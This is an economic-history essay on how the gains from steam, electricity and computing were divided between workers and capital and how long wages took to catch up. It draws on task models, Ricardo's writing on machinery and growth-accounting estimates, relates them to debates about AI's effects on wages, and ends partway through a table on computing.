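# How the gains from steam, electricity and computing were shared, and how long it took

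## Three technologies and the ways a gain can be shared

Economic historians call a technology general-purpose when most industries come to use it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions. Steam power, electricity and computing are the three standard cases. Each raised what a whole economy could produce, but workers, owners, consumers and regions got different shares of the increase, and some waited decades for theirs. Economists now use these histories to argue about artificial intelligence, and much of the argument is about whether markets alone will, given time, spread the gains from a new technology to most people.

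### The definition and the standard three

The definition of a general purpose technology comes from a mid-1990s paper by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) restates its three tests: the technology spreads to most sectors, it improves over time and so keeps lowering its users' costs, and it makes new products and processes easier to invent. Electric motors illustrate the last test. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reports that the first factories to buy them used them to turn the same overhead shafts and leather belts that a steam engine had turned. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) traces the larger savings to a later step, when firms put a separate motor on each machine and could then lay out the whole factory on one floor in the order of the work.

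None of the tests has a natural cut-off. Jovanovic and Rousseau concede that most technologies pass each test to some degree, and the lists of qualifying technologies have grown as a result. David and Wright worried that the concept was "getting out of hand" when they looked at a list that ran from the waterwheel to lasers and included the factory system.

Steam, electricity and computing stay on most shortened lists of major technologies, partly because nearly every workplace needs power and information, and partly because all three left long runs of statistics. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) could therefore compare them by a single method, using Britain in 1780–1860 for steam, the United States in 1899–1929 for electricity, and the United States in 1974–2000 for computing. Because the steam data come from a different country, a difference between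 steam and electricity may really be a difference between Britain and the United States.

The three technologies also meet the tests to different degrees. In 1870, a century after James Watt's engine, mining and cotton textiles still accounted for almost half of British steam power, and steam was hardly used in farming or in any service except transport. Electricity spread most broadly, since every branch of American manufacturing adopted it at about the same time. Computing improved by far the fastest. Jovanovic and Rousseau find that, relative to other prices, the price of electricity fell about tenfold over the twentieth century, while the price of computers fell about ten-thousandfold in the four decades after 1960.

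### When each one arrived

The steam figures below come from Crafts's *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), the electric drive figures from Devine, the household figure from Jovanovic and Rousseau, and the shares of people using computers at work from Esposito and Zhang's *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026).

| | First practical use | The version that made it cheap | Widespread use |
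|---|---|---|---|
| Steam (Britain) | Newcomen engines in mines; Watt's improved engine, patented 1769 | High-pressure engines, worthwhile in textile mills from the 1840s | Level with water power in 1830; about nine-tenths of steam, water and wind power combined in 1870 |
| Electricity (US) | Edison's Pearl Street power station, 1882; probably the first factory motor, 1883 | Power sent over long distances from Niagara, mid-1890s; lower utility rates from 1914–17 | Ahead of steam in factories by 1920; 78 per cent of factory drive capacity and nearly 70 per cent of homes in 1929 |
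| Computing (US) | Mainframes, in use by 1952 | Microprocessor, 1971; first mass-market personal computers, 1977; IBM PC, 1981 | 25 per cent of employed adults use a computer at work in 1984, 56 per cent in 2003 |

Steam power became cheap long after Watt's patent, the most famous date in the table. By Crafts's estimates, a horsepower of steam cost a mill in the Manchester area about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910. Much of the fall came from engines using less coal. The Newcomen engine burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower per hour, and Watt's burned 12.5. High-pressure steam cut this to 5 pounds by the middle of the nineteenth century and 2 by the early twentieth.

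How long a technology took depends on the start date, and historians choose different ones. Jovanovic and Rousseau begin each era when the technology reaches one per cent of use in the median sector, which gives 1894 for electricity and 1971 for computing. Starting instead from the Pearl Street power station in 1882 adds twelve years to electricity's delay, and starting from the mainframes of 1952 adds nineteen to computing's.

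### Who can receive a gain

When a machine raises output, workers may receive some of the gain as higher pay. This is measured by the real consumption wage, which is money pay divided by the prices of the things workers buy. Gains may also go to owners of capital (machines, buildings, company shares) as profits and interest, and to landowners as rent, which can climb steeply around a coalfield or a growing mill town. Inventors and the firms that hold their patents collect royalties and, for a while, monopoly profits. National accounts mostly count these as capital income, so historians have to look for them in patent records and company accounts.

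Consumers gain when prices fall or when they can buy something that did not exist before. Price indices measure falling prices fairly well but new goods badly. Particular places gain too, and the evidence for this is in regional wages, employment and output per head. These groups overlap, since a weaver also bought cloth and a pensioner today probably owns shares.

A very small economy shows how the main measures fit together. Suppose 100 workers produce 1,000 sacks of grain a year and nothing else. Labour productivity, which is output per worker, is 10 sacks. Each worker earns 6 sacks, so wages come to 600. The people who own the ploughs take 250 sacks and the landlords 150. The labour share is then 60 per cent, the capital share 25 and the land share 15. Now a better plough raises output to 1,500 sacks with the same 100 workers. Here are three of the ways that the economy could divide it:

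| | Before | Pay stands still | Pay rises half as fast as output | Pay keeps pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker (sacks) | 10 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Real wage (sacks) | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 9 |
| Labour share | 60% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Capital share | 25% | 45% | 35% | 25% |
| Land share | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |

The labour share is the real wage divided by output per worker, so it falls whenever pay grows more slowly than productivity. It can fall while workers get richer, as it does where pay rises by a quarter to 7.5 sacks. A fall in the labour share therefore does not show that anyone is poorer, nor does a rise in wages show that workers got a proportionate part of the gain.

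In the grain economy workers eat what they produce, but in real economies the prices of what workers buy and the prices of what the economy produces can change at different rates. So economists also calculate a real product wage, which uses the economy's own output prices and is the right wage to compare with productivity. Averages can also hide differences between workers. The average would stay at 6 sacks if all 100 workers still earned 6, or if 80 earned 7 and the other 20, whose work the plough had taken over, earned 2. Economists call what happened to those 20 displacement.

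### Two delays

The wait between an invention and a better life for ordinary workers has two parts. The productivity lag is the time from a technology's first practical use to a visible rise in national productivity. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003), the working-paper version of the steam study, puts this lag at about 80 years for steam, counting from Watt, and about 40 for electricity, counting from the first commercial power stations. The wage lag is the further time until typical workers' real pay rises by a comparable amount. Its best-known case is Engels' pause, the economic historian Robert Allen's name for the decades of the British Industrial Revolution when output per worker rose and real wages hardly did. According to the summary of Allen's findings in *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025), wages kept up with productivity only after the mid-nineteenth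 century.

During a productivity lag, there is not yet much extra output to divide, though some workers may already be losing their jobs. During a wage lag, the extra output exists but goes to people other than the typical worker.

A working life seems the natural yardstick for judging whether gains have taken too long to reach workers. Suppose someone works for 40 years while productivity grows by one per cent a year, but their real pay never changes. Had their pay kept pace, they would have earned the equivalent of almost 49 years at the starting wage instead of 40. If wages catch up in year 41, only people still at work then benefit. Economists who find that wages and productivity end up together over a century are right about the century, but this worker has lost nearly nine years' pay and cannot get it back. Parents may value what their children gain, and that is a real consideration,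 but it is different from being paid themselves.

### The belief that gains spread by themselves

The automatic-spread assumption is the view that markets alone will, given time, spread the gains from a new technology to most people. The argument for it is serious. A firm that cuts its costs lowers its prices to win customers from rivals. Buyers then spend what they save on other things, which other people must make. New firms appear and hire, often for new tasks, meaning work that did not exist before and that people do better than machines. Workers move to the better-paid jobs, and employers elsewhere have to raise pay to keep their staff.

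For the computing era, Esposito and Zhang find from US Census records that employment in firms already operating before 1978 fell by 5.7 million over the following twenty years, while firms that started up in 1978 or later had added 43 million jobs by 1998. This is good evidence that new firms can more than replace lost jobs. The figures do not cover pay, however, or show whether new firms hired the people whom old firms let go.

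The assumption comes in stronger and weaker forms when applied to AI. Shin (2023) reported in *Fortune* that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen believed AI could bring "a utopia of shared wealth and super productivity". *No, AI Will Not Skyrocket Income Inequality* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, is blunter. It mocks the mathematical models behind gloomier forecasts and instead offers a single calculation, in which output multiplied by one plus the rate of productivity growth gives the size of the new economy. The calculation is correct, but it applies equally to all three divisions of the 1,500 sacks, so the argument has to rest on the competition and hiring described above.

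City Journal's *AI Policy Should Focus on Diffusion, Not Redistribution* takes a more moderate position. It criticises a group whose founders want higher taxes on capital, a larger safety net and stronger labour protections, and argues that governments should focus on getting AI into wide use. This departs a little from the idea that gains spread automatically, since someone must act to spread the technology, even if the income then spreads unaided.

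The most interesting version to my mind's eye of a sceptic is numerical.

Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) considers a scenario in which AI displaces three-quarters of labour income, the economy grows by 10 per cent a year, and labour's share falls to 22.9 per cent. A transfer of only 5.3 per cent of GDP would then keep workers as a whole where they would have been without AI, and governments could achieve part of it by taxing labour less and other things more. Together, these figures imply that workers would need 28.2 per cent of the larger GDP to be as well off as without AI, and that before any transfer they would be nearly a fifth worse off. The calculation suggests that sharing the gains would be cheap, but it assumes that someone decides to share them.

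People can be optimistic about AI without assuming that its benefits will come automatically. Ben-Ishai, Dean and colleagues (2024), all at Google or its parent company, expect very large benefits but write in *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* that these "will not come automatically".

The record would support automatic spread if typical real pay had followed productivity well within a working life, including in countries with weak unions and thin social insurance, and if most displaced workers had found work at close to their old pay. Long wage lags or lasting losses among the displaced would count against it. In the model of Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, wages grow faster than GDP for workers who are essential to building AI, grow in line with GDP for workers whom AI does not displace, and fall for workers whose labour AI substitutes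 for. Whether gains spread to most people in such a world also depends on how many are in each group.

The eventual rise in wages is limited evidence of how technology's gains are shared, because governments were also acting in the meantime. American industrial workers' real hourly pay was 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, while factories were electrifying fast. David and Wright link that rise most directly to the end of mass immigration from Europe, which the First World War interrupted and Congress then closed off by law.

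Transformative AI means AI that would affect the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, argues that if AI came to replace human labour in most domains, the nearest precedents would be the Industrial Revolution and the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming. On that view, electricity and computing may be less relevant cases than steam, although their statistics are much better.

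### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show which outcomes are possible and under what conditions, but not which of them happened. Growth accounting, the main tool for dating the productivity lag, splits the growth of output into the contributions of labour, capital, land and total factor productivity (TFP), the part that more labour, capital and land do not explain. Crafts cautions that it measures how much growth came through steam, not how much slower growth would have been without steam, since investors would have put their money into something else.

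National series of wages and profits come closest to showing who got what, but they cannot separate the effects of a technology from those of wars, harvests and population growth in the same years. Local studies can partly do so, because they compare factories or districts that adopted a machine with similar ones that did not. The two kinds of evidence often seem to contradict each other, but they need not. If half of the 100 grain workers in the earlier example work on farms with the new plough and earn 7 sacks each, while the other half earn 5, a local study would find that adopters pay 40 per cent more. The national average would still be 6 sacks, as it was before the plough. Both findings would be true if adopters raised pay by taking business from their neighbours.

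Records of individual careers show what happened to displaced workers, which averages hide, though historians lose track of many who moved away or changed trades. Regional data show whether gains stayed near the first adopters. Price data show what people gained as buyers, even if their wages never changed. The most telling comparisons for testing the assumption itself may be between places that had the same technology but different laws, unions or schools, since these come closest to isolating the effect of deliberate action. There are few such cases, and the places usually differed in other ways too.

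## When theory says productivity raises wages

In economic theory, employers pay more to workers who produce more only under certain conditions. Those conditions determine whether a machine that makes a country richer also makes its workers richer. People who expect a technology's gains to spread by themselves usually assume that pay will rise with output.

### Why pay follows the marginal product

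After the better plough arrives, the grain economy's 100 workers grow 1,500 sacks, or 15 each. A farmer deciding whether to hire another worker compares the wage with the grain that person would add to the harvest, not with the average of 15 sacks. Economists call this added grain the marginal product of labour. If another worker would add 8 sacks and the going wage is 6, farmers gain by hiring, and they bid against each other for workers until the wage reaches 8. If another worker would add only 5, farmers stop hiring and dismiss people until workers accept 5.

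The average and marginal products of labour usually move together. But when ploughs take over so much of the work that an extra worker has little left to do, output per worker can rise by half while the marginal product stays flat or falls. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, name two cases in which the link between productivity and wages is guaranteed. In the first, labour's share of output is fixed, so pay is always the same fraction of output per worker. In the second, doubling all inputs doubles output, and firms can get as much capital as they want without its cost rising. Otherwise, they write, "there is no such guarantee".

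### The task model

Labour economists study the link with a task model, which divides production into many tasks, each done by a person or a machine. Automation moves tasks from people to machines. Pascual Restrepo, who has surveyed this research, describes two opposite effects on workers. The productivity effect occurs because automation lowers costs, and firms that sell more as a result need more people for the remaining tasks. The displacement effect occurs because the workers who used to do the automated tasks now have to compete for a smaller set of jobs.

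New tasks have the opposite effect. Railways, for example, created jobs for signalmen and engine drivers that no machine could do. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, find that such tasks always raise both the demand for labour and labour's share of income. Automation also leads to capital accumulation. It makes machines more profitable, so investors build more of them, and people in the remaining tasks become more productive because they have more equipment.

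### One change, two results

A small formula shows how these forces combine. Let K be the number of machines, L the number of workers and m the share of tasks that machines do. Output is

Y = (K/m)^m × (L/(1−m))^(1−m)

Machines are spread over a share m of the tasks, and workers over the rest. K is the number of machines, measured in units that each do as much of a task as one worker. If the number of workers, L, rises by one per cent, output, Y, rises by (1−m) per cent. The marginal product of labour, and therefore the wage, is (1−m)Y/L, so labour's share of income is 1−m.

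Suppose L is 1 and machines take over another tenth of all tasks, raising m from 0.4 to 0.5. The table shows the effect in an economy with few machines and in one with many.

| | Few machines (K = 1.2) | Many machines (K = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 2.11 to 2.19 (up 4%) | 4.92 to 6.32 (up 28%) |
| Wage | 1.27 to 1.10 (down 13%) | 2.95 to 3.16 (up 7%) |
| Labour share | 60% to 50% | 60% to 50% |
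| Income of machine owners | 0.84 to 1.10 (up 30%) | 1.97 to 3.16 (up 61%) |
| Cost of a task done by machine, as a share of its cost done by a worker, before the change | 56% | 7% |

The technology and the fall in labour's share are the same in both columns, so the amount of capital decides whether the wage rises or falls. Workers go from receiving 60 per cent of output to receiving 50, so output has to grow by a fifth just to keep the wage where it was. It grows that much only where machines are plentiful and therefore cheap, because a machine can then do a task for 7 per cent of what a worker costs. Where machines are scarce, the saving is under half. Firms still make the change because it saves money, but the wage falls. With these numbers, the break-even point is a little over 5 machines per worker.

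In the economy with few machines, the change raises what each machine earns from 0.70 to 0.91, which gives investors a reason to build more. The wage returns to 1.27 once the number of machines has grown by a third, to 1.6. That takes about fifteen years if capital per worker grows by 2 per cent a year, and twenty-nine if it grows by 1 per cent. If investors keep building until a machine earns 0.70 again, the wage ends up about 12 per cent above where it started. A long wage lag can therefore arise in a perfectly competitive economy, without cheating or coercion.

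The optimistic case in modern theory rests on this recovery. In *Robot Arithmetic* (2019), Caselli and Manning show that new technology raises average wages if investment goods, such as machines and buildings, become cheaper relative to consumer goods, as they appear to have in the data. In the longer working-paper version, they add the condition that competition must not weaken. They also find that some groups of workers may lose even when the average rises, unless people can move freely between occupations or someone compensates the losers.

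The recovery also depends on whether the new machines do more of the tasks already automated, which helps workers, or take over new tasks, which may not. Acemoglu (2024) points out that the standard result, that more capital always raises wages under competition and constant returns, assumes firms go on using the same techniques. Suppose that, while the number of machines grows to 1.6, firms automate another tenth of tasks, raising m to 0.6. The wage then drops to 1.04 instead of returning to 1.27.

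Wages also depend on how easily machines replace people. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), wages fall when each unit of AI capital replaces a fixed amount of labour, and rise when AI and labour complement each other. The formula suggests what happens in models where AI does every task, since for any fixed number of machines, the wage approaches zero as m approaches 1.

### Ricardo changes his mind

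The economist David Ricardo argued both sides of this question within two years. In December 1819, during a House of Commons debate on Robert Owen's plan for co-operative villages, he said that "machinery did not lessen the demand for labour", according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. If manufacturers made more cotton than they could sell at a profit, he said, they would move their time and capital into something else. He also said that wages depended on the proportion of capital to population, which is close to what the two economies in the table show.

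In a new chapter of the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1821), Ricardo withdrew this opinion. He had supposed that when a machine put stocking-makers out of work, the capital that had paid them still existed and would soon pay them to make something else. He now wrote that his mistake was to assume that whenever a society's net income (its profits and rents) rose, its gross income, on which workers mainly depend, rose too.

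His example shows how the two can diverge. A capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 goes on wages. Each year the workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, which replaces the wages and leaves £2,000 in profit. One year the capitalist sets half of them to building a machine while the other half produce as usual. By the end of the year they have made a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. The capitalist is as rich as before and takes the usual £2,000, but part of the capital that used to pay wages is now tied up in the machine. Only £5,500 is left for next year's wages, so more than half of the workers lose their jobs.

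The capitalist loses nothing by this and so has no reason to hesitate. Ricardo concluded that the workers' belief that machinery often harmed them was "not founded on prejudice and error". In his example, workers suffer because total output falls from £15,000 to £7,500. In the task model's economy with few machines, pay falls even though output rises, so growth does not prove that workers are gaining.

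Ricardo's numbers work only under tight assumptions, which Freni and Salvadori (2016) try to recover in *Ricardo on Machinery*. In one of their reconstructions, the economy is not growing and the machine is useful only on land better than the worst under cultivation, so landlords collect the extra harvest as rent. If that harvest were worth at least £8,250 and the landlords spent it on goods made without machines, total employment would be at least as high as before. Freni and Salvadori do not think the strong assumptions make the harm to workers rare, since the assumptions are meant to isolate the mechanism. Their result does show that employment depends heavily on what those who gain from the machine buy. Ricardo himself remarked that a landlord who hired servants did more for the demand for labour than one who bought fine furniture.

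Ricardo also expected the harm to pass. Cheaper goods would let capitalists save more, and the savings would in time employ as many people as before. John Ramsay McCulloch, a fellow economist and until then an ally on the question, thought the harm hardly arose. *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery* (2019) traces his argument, first set out in 1821, that expanding production would re-employ displaced workers. Both relied on the growth of capital, and they disagreed largely over whether it came soon enough.

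Nobody knows exactly why Ricardo changed his mind about machinery. Acemoglu and Johnson think it was probably because of the distress of the handloom weavers, whose pay collapsed as factories adopted the power loom. Ricardo sat on a parliamentary committee on poor relief. In 1817 he had rejected in writing the argument he later accepted, when the writer John Barton put it to him by letter. Acemoglu and Johnson's explanation is plausible, and the evidence for it is circumstantial. The weavers' protests peaked in 1818–19, but Ricardo was still defending machinery in December 1819.

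In May 1823 hand weavers from Stockport petitioned Parliament for a minimum wage and complained about machines. George Philips, an MP who knew Lancashire, answered that "where machinery was used the wages were the highest". According to Hansard, Ricardo replied that he meant "the working classes generally", not workers in one manufacture, because machines threw extra labour onto the whole market. Both men could have been right, just as a local study can find high pay on farms with the new plough while the national average stays flat. Ricardo still said he would not tolerate any law against machinery, because other countries would use it and undersell Britain.

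### New tasks and worker power

Acemoglu and Johnson of MIT use this history to argue against what they call the "productivity bandwagon", the belief that any rise in productivity raises wages. They argue that workers share in the gains when two conditions hold. Technology must create new tasks for people, or at least lead to enough hiring in related trades, and workers must have enough power to claim part of what they help to produce.

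They use cotton to illustrate each half of the first condition. Mechanical spinning made yarn so cheap that hand weaving boomed and absorbed many former spinners. When machines came to weaving, spinning was already mechanised and no other trade was growing fast enough to absorb the weavers. By their account, new tasks became widespread in Britain only after about 1850, with the railways and with factories that needed designers, repairers and clerks.

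On the second condition, they point out that fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832 and that workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. They cite models in which workers and firms bargain over pay, and firms keep most of any gain when workers have little bargaining power. In other models, employers can coerce workers, and pay may fall as productivity rises.

Power has no role in the competitive economy of the worked example, where an employer who pays less than the marginal product loses workers to rivals, and a union that wins more than that loses jobs for its members. So the second condition makes sense only if employers have some control over pay. Acemoglu and Johnson offer evidence that they did. Contemporary sources describe an understanding among factory owners not to hire anyone who had quit another employer in the same area, which would keep rivals from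 bidding up wages. The example of cotton does not show whether such agreements were strong enough to hold down wages across a whole country.

Neither condition is necessary for wages to rise. In the economy with many machines, the wage rises by 7 per cent with no new tasks and no unions. Acemoglu and Johnson accept that automation can raise pay if it raises productivity enough. Their argument works better as an explanation of what it takes for pay to keep pace with productivity. Labour's share in the formula is 1−m, so extra machines can raise the wage but cannot restore the tenth of income that labour lost. That would take new tasks for people, bargaining or redistribution.

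### Falling share, rising wage

In one of the three divisions of the grain, pay rose while labour's share fell. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, work out when automation has that result. A lower labour share reduces pay directly, but the automation that lowers it may raise output enough to more than make up the loss. They prove that in a competitive economy with constant returns, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on capital per worker. Further automation raises pay when labour's share is above that level and lowers pay when it is below.

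Both economies in the table illustrate the theorem. With K at 1.2, the wage is highest when labour gets about 76 per cent of income, so at a labour share of 60 per cent automation has already gone past the point where it raises the wage. With K at 10, the wage peaks at a labour share of about 46 per cent, so automation that cuts the share from 60 to 50 per cent raises the wage. Acemoglu and Johnson could accept all of this, because the dispute is over which side of the peak real economies are on.

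Autor and Kausik estimate that labour's share of income is above the level that would maximise wages in the United States and eleven other rich countries. By their estimate, a one per cent fall in labour's share raises the average American wage by 2.4 per cent. They attribute about 16 per cent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share, and most of the rest to total factor productivity and more capital per worker. In the other eleven countries, labour's share rose slightly after 1995, which by the same method reduced wage growth by about 6 per cent.

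They state that they assume competition. If labour's share fell because firms gained market power or kept more of the profits, they expect wages to have fallen with it. Their list of explanations for the American decline includes market structure and weaker unions as well as technology. The 16 per cent figure therefore applies only if technology or capital accumulation caused the whole fall, and any part that came from market power should have lowered wages instead.

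The units of measurement raise a more serious problem. To work out how much output rises when machines take over tasks, we need to know how well the machines do them. The worked example accounts for this by counting machines in worker-equivalents. Autor and Kausik measure capital in dollars or euros and labour in hours, and their formula for the wage effect contains the logarithm of capital per hour. The American estimate implies roughly 200 dollars of capital per hour of work, and the logarithm of 200 is about 5.3. If the same capital is measured in thousands of dollars, it is 0.2 per hour, and the logarithm of 0.2 is about −1.6. If their fitted parameter stayed the same, a falling labour share would then lower wages.

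The two calculations describe the same economy in different units. Choosing dollars roughly amounts to assuming that a dollar of capital does as much in a newly automated task as an hour of work, which would make almost any automation a bargain. The data do not test this assumption, because the equation fitted to them takes the term as given. The choice of units affects the 16 per cent figure and the verdict on the twelve countries, but not the theorem.

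### Questions for the historical record

Theory does not determine how large each effect is. Restrepo finds "wide qualitative support" for displacement, but that does not establish how much of it a given machine caused or how much the productivity effect offset. For steam, one clue to the saving is the cost of a horsepower, which barely changed between 1800 and 1830. If steam saved mill owners little in those decades, the example with few machines would lead us to expect stagnant pay even without weak bargaining. Robert Allen's growth model of industrial Britain, which also gives scarce capital a central role, reproduces the wage and profit figures it was built to explain.

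How long wages take to recover also depends on who saves. In *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018) assume that only capitalists and skilled workers save. They find that automation is "good for growth and bad for equality", with real wages falling at first in the main version of their model. Pay recovers sooner if the people who receive the gains invest them in more machines of the same kind, but it may take much longer if they spend the gains or, as Ricardo feared, invest them abroad.

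Scarce capital and weak bargaining power among workers can each keep wages flat, so historians cannot distinguish them from wage data alone. Profit data help a little. Where capital is scarce, returns should be high at first, then fall as investment catches up and pay recovers. Where employers hold pay down, profits can stay high after machines become plentiful, and similar workers may earn different amounts depending on their employer. Historians can look for both patterns if they can first establish when the technology raised output.

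## How long each technology took to raise national productivity

To find out when a technology raised output, economists apply growth accounting to that technology alone instead of to the whole economy.

### The sum for one technology

A technology can add to output per worker because workers have more of it to work with, in the form of engines, motors or computers. Economists call this capital deepening. Its contribution is the growth of that equipment per worker, multiplied by the share of national income that the equipment earns for its owners. The industry that supplies the technology may also become more efficient, so that the same power or computing takes fewer resources to provide. That contribution is the industry's TFP growth multiplied by its sales as a share of GDP. Written out:

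contribution to labour productivity growth = (equipment's share of income × growth of equipment per worker) + (industry's sales ÷ GDP × industry's TFP growth)

Crafts estimates that railways, for example, added 0.26 percentage points a year to the growth of British output per worker between 1850 and 1870. Capital deepening contributed 0.12 points, as railway capital per worker grew by 5.9 per cent a year and railway profits were 2.1 per cent of GDP. Growth in the railways' total factor productivity (TFP) contributed the other 0.14, as their TFP grew by 3.5 per cent a year and their sales were 4 per cent of GDP.

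A new technology's equipment almost inevitably adds little to growth at first, because its contribution is weighted by its share of national income. If that share is a thousandth, doubling the equipment in a year adds only about a tenth of a percentage point to growth.

Crafts had no direct efficiency figures for steam engines in mills and mines, so he used the money that users saved as power became cheaper. Between 1870 and 1910 the yearly cost of a horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. Multiplying the £3.9 saving by the 9.66 million horsepower in use gives £37.7 million. This was 1.84 per cent of GDP, or about 0.05 percentage points a year over the forty years.

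The formula leaves out spillovers, the gains that users of a technology make without paying its suppliers for them. For example, a manufacturer might copy a better factory layout from a neighbour. Spillovers are hard to measure, and the size of electricity's contribution depends mostly on them.

### Steam: little before 1830

Crafts adds up engines, railways and steamships as follows, in percentage points of British labour productivity growth a year:

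| | 1760–1800 | 1800–30 | 1830–50 | 1850–70 | 1870–1910 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engines in mills and mines | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Railways | – | – | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Steamships | – | – | – | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| All steam | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

According to *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020), output per worker in Britain grew by 0.31 per cent a year between 1800 and 1830 and by 0.92 per cent a year between 1830 and 1860. Steam supplied less than a tenth of the growth in the earlier period and less than a third in the later one. Steam accounts for roughly two-fifths of the acceleration between the two periods.

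In 1830 Britain's steam engines supplied only about 165,000 horsepower and made up about 1.5 per cent of the country's capital. Low-pressure engines burned so much coal that water power stayed competitive for many users. High-pressure engines burned less, and by the early 1830s they were saving the tin mines of Cornwall, where coal was expensive, £84,300 worth of coal a year. Lancashire mill owners did not adopt them, because their coal was cheap, the engines cost more to install and a cotton mill needed very steady power. A new design, the Lancashire boiler, made high pressure worthwhile there in the 1840s.

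The coal problem was worse at sea, because every ton of fuel displaced a ton of cargo. Steamships burned about 10 pounds of coal per horsepower per hour in the early nineteenth century and half that by the early 1850s. Even in 1870 they could not profitably travel much more than 3,500 miles, and steam voyages from Britain to the Far East became viable only by the 1890s.

Steam also reached few industries. Textiles, metals and machine-making, the trades people associate with the Industrial Revolution, employed 13.4 per cent of British workers in 1851, so even very fast progress there could raise average national productivity only a little.

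The table may understate steam's effect because it leaves out other inventions that steam made possible. Crafts tested this by crediting steam with all the TFP growth in cotton, wool and iron between 1780 and 1860, which adds 0.22 percentage points a year to its contribution. That is about ten times steam's measured contribution before 1830. The assumption is deliberately extreme, because inventors developed the major textile machines of the eighteenth century for other sources of power. Spillovers from steam were probably larger after 1861, when the first Corliss engine arrived in Britain, because its smoother and more economical power helped factories to grow. If so, including them would place steam's effect even later.

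Steam engines therefore can't have contributed much to the slow growth of British wages before 1830. Machines in general may still have held wages down, since spinning machines powered by waterwheels displaced spinners just as steam-powered ones did.

### Electricity and the dynamo argument

The economic historian Paul David made the best-known attempt to explain why electricity took so long to raise productivity. His 1990 paper "The Dynamo and the Computer" (a dynamo is an electric generator) used electrification as an analogy for the disappointing early record of computers, as the newsletter article *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* recounts.

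A mill that already had a working steam engine, shafts and belts had little reason to scrap them. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical drive power in American factories in 1900, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* Many firms that did buy motors used "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for a cluster of machines. This saved some energy but left the factory much as it was.

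The larger savings came only with unit drive, a separate motor on each machine. It let firms arrange machines more freely, do without the heavy shafts and the thick walls that had supported them, and stop one department without stopping the rest. Firms usually needed a new building to get all these benefits, and many built one only during the investment boom of the 1920s, after electricity rates had fallen. On David's account, productivity rose when firms rebuilt and reorganised, decades after the first motors.

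David and Wright report that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, as one would expect from electricity, which all of them used. Capital per unit of output rose in all 17 major groups between 1899 and 1909 but fell in 15 of them during the 1920s.

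In the same decade, Ford's assembly methods also spread, and labour became more expensive after mass immigration ended, which pushed employers to hire more carefully and keep workers longer. David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of these changes and electrification. They compared industries that adopted unit drive faster with those that adopted it more slowly, and Crafts takes their result to mean that unit drive contributed 2.4 points a year to manufacturing TFP growth, nearly half of the total. Manufacturing was about 30 per cent of the economy, so this would add about 0.7 points to national growth. Including the gains from more electrical equipment and more efficient power stations, Crafts puts electricity's whole contribution at 0.98 points a year in 1919–29 and 0.56 over 1899–1929. Without spillovers, the figure for the 1920s would be only about 0.3.

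Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, re-estimated electricity's effect using data on 38 industries and a better allowance for rising education, and reached a much smaller figure. They find that TFP in the private economy grew by 1.63 per cent a year in the 1920s and attribute 0.23 points of that to electricity, about 0.07 from the electrical industries themselves and 0.16 from spillovers in manufacturing. Manufacturing was about a quarter of the economy on their figures, so 0.16 points nationally implies roughly two-thirds of a point of manufacturing TFP growth a year, compared with the earlier 2.4. Replacing the spillover in Crafts's sum with theirs lowers electricity's total contribution in the 1920s from 0.98 to about 0.44, close to steam's contribution in its best period.

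The lower figure is based on more data and deserves more weight. Both estimates may be confounded, because industries that installed many motors may have been improving for other reasons. The timing of the gains is more certain than their size. Bakker and colleagues also found spillovers from electric motors in the 1920s, but detected none in the 1930s.

Habit and old buildings were only some of the obstacles to electrification. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, reports that many manufacturers did not electrify despite large potential gains, and considers finance and infrastructure as possible reasons. Factories near cheap hydropower benefited quickly. If the price of power and access to loans did much to determine how fast factories electrified, the forty-year lag was partly a result of how Americans financed and supplied electricity,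 and better arrangements might have shortened it.

### Computing and the Solow paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This became known as the Solow paradox, and economists spent about a decade trying to explain it. Crafts thinks it needed less explaining than they supposed. Between 1974 and 1990 the stock of computer hardware in American firms grew by 28.8 per cent a year, but hardware earned only one per cent of national income. Multiplying the two gives hardware's contribution to growth, about 0.29 percentage points a year, which is easy to overlook.

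The fullest accounts come from Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel of the Federal Reserve. Crafts gives their 2002 figures for American business outside farming, which count software and communications equipment as well as computers:

| Per cent or percentage points a year | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of labour productivity | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |
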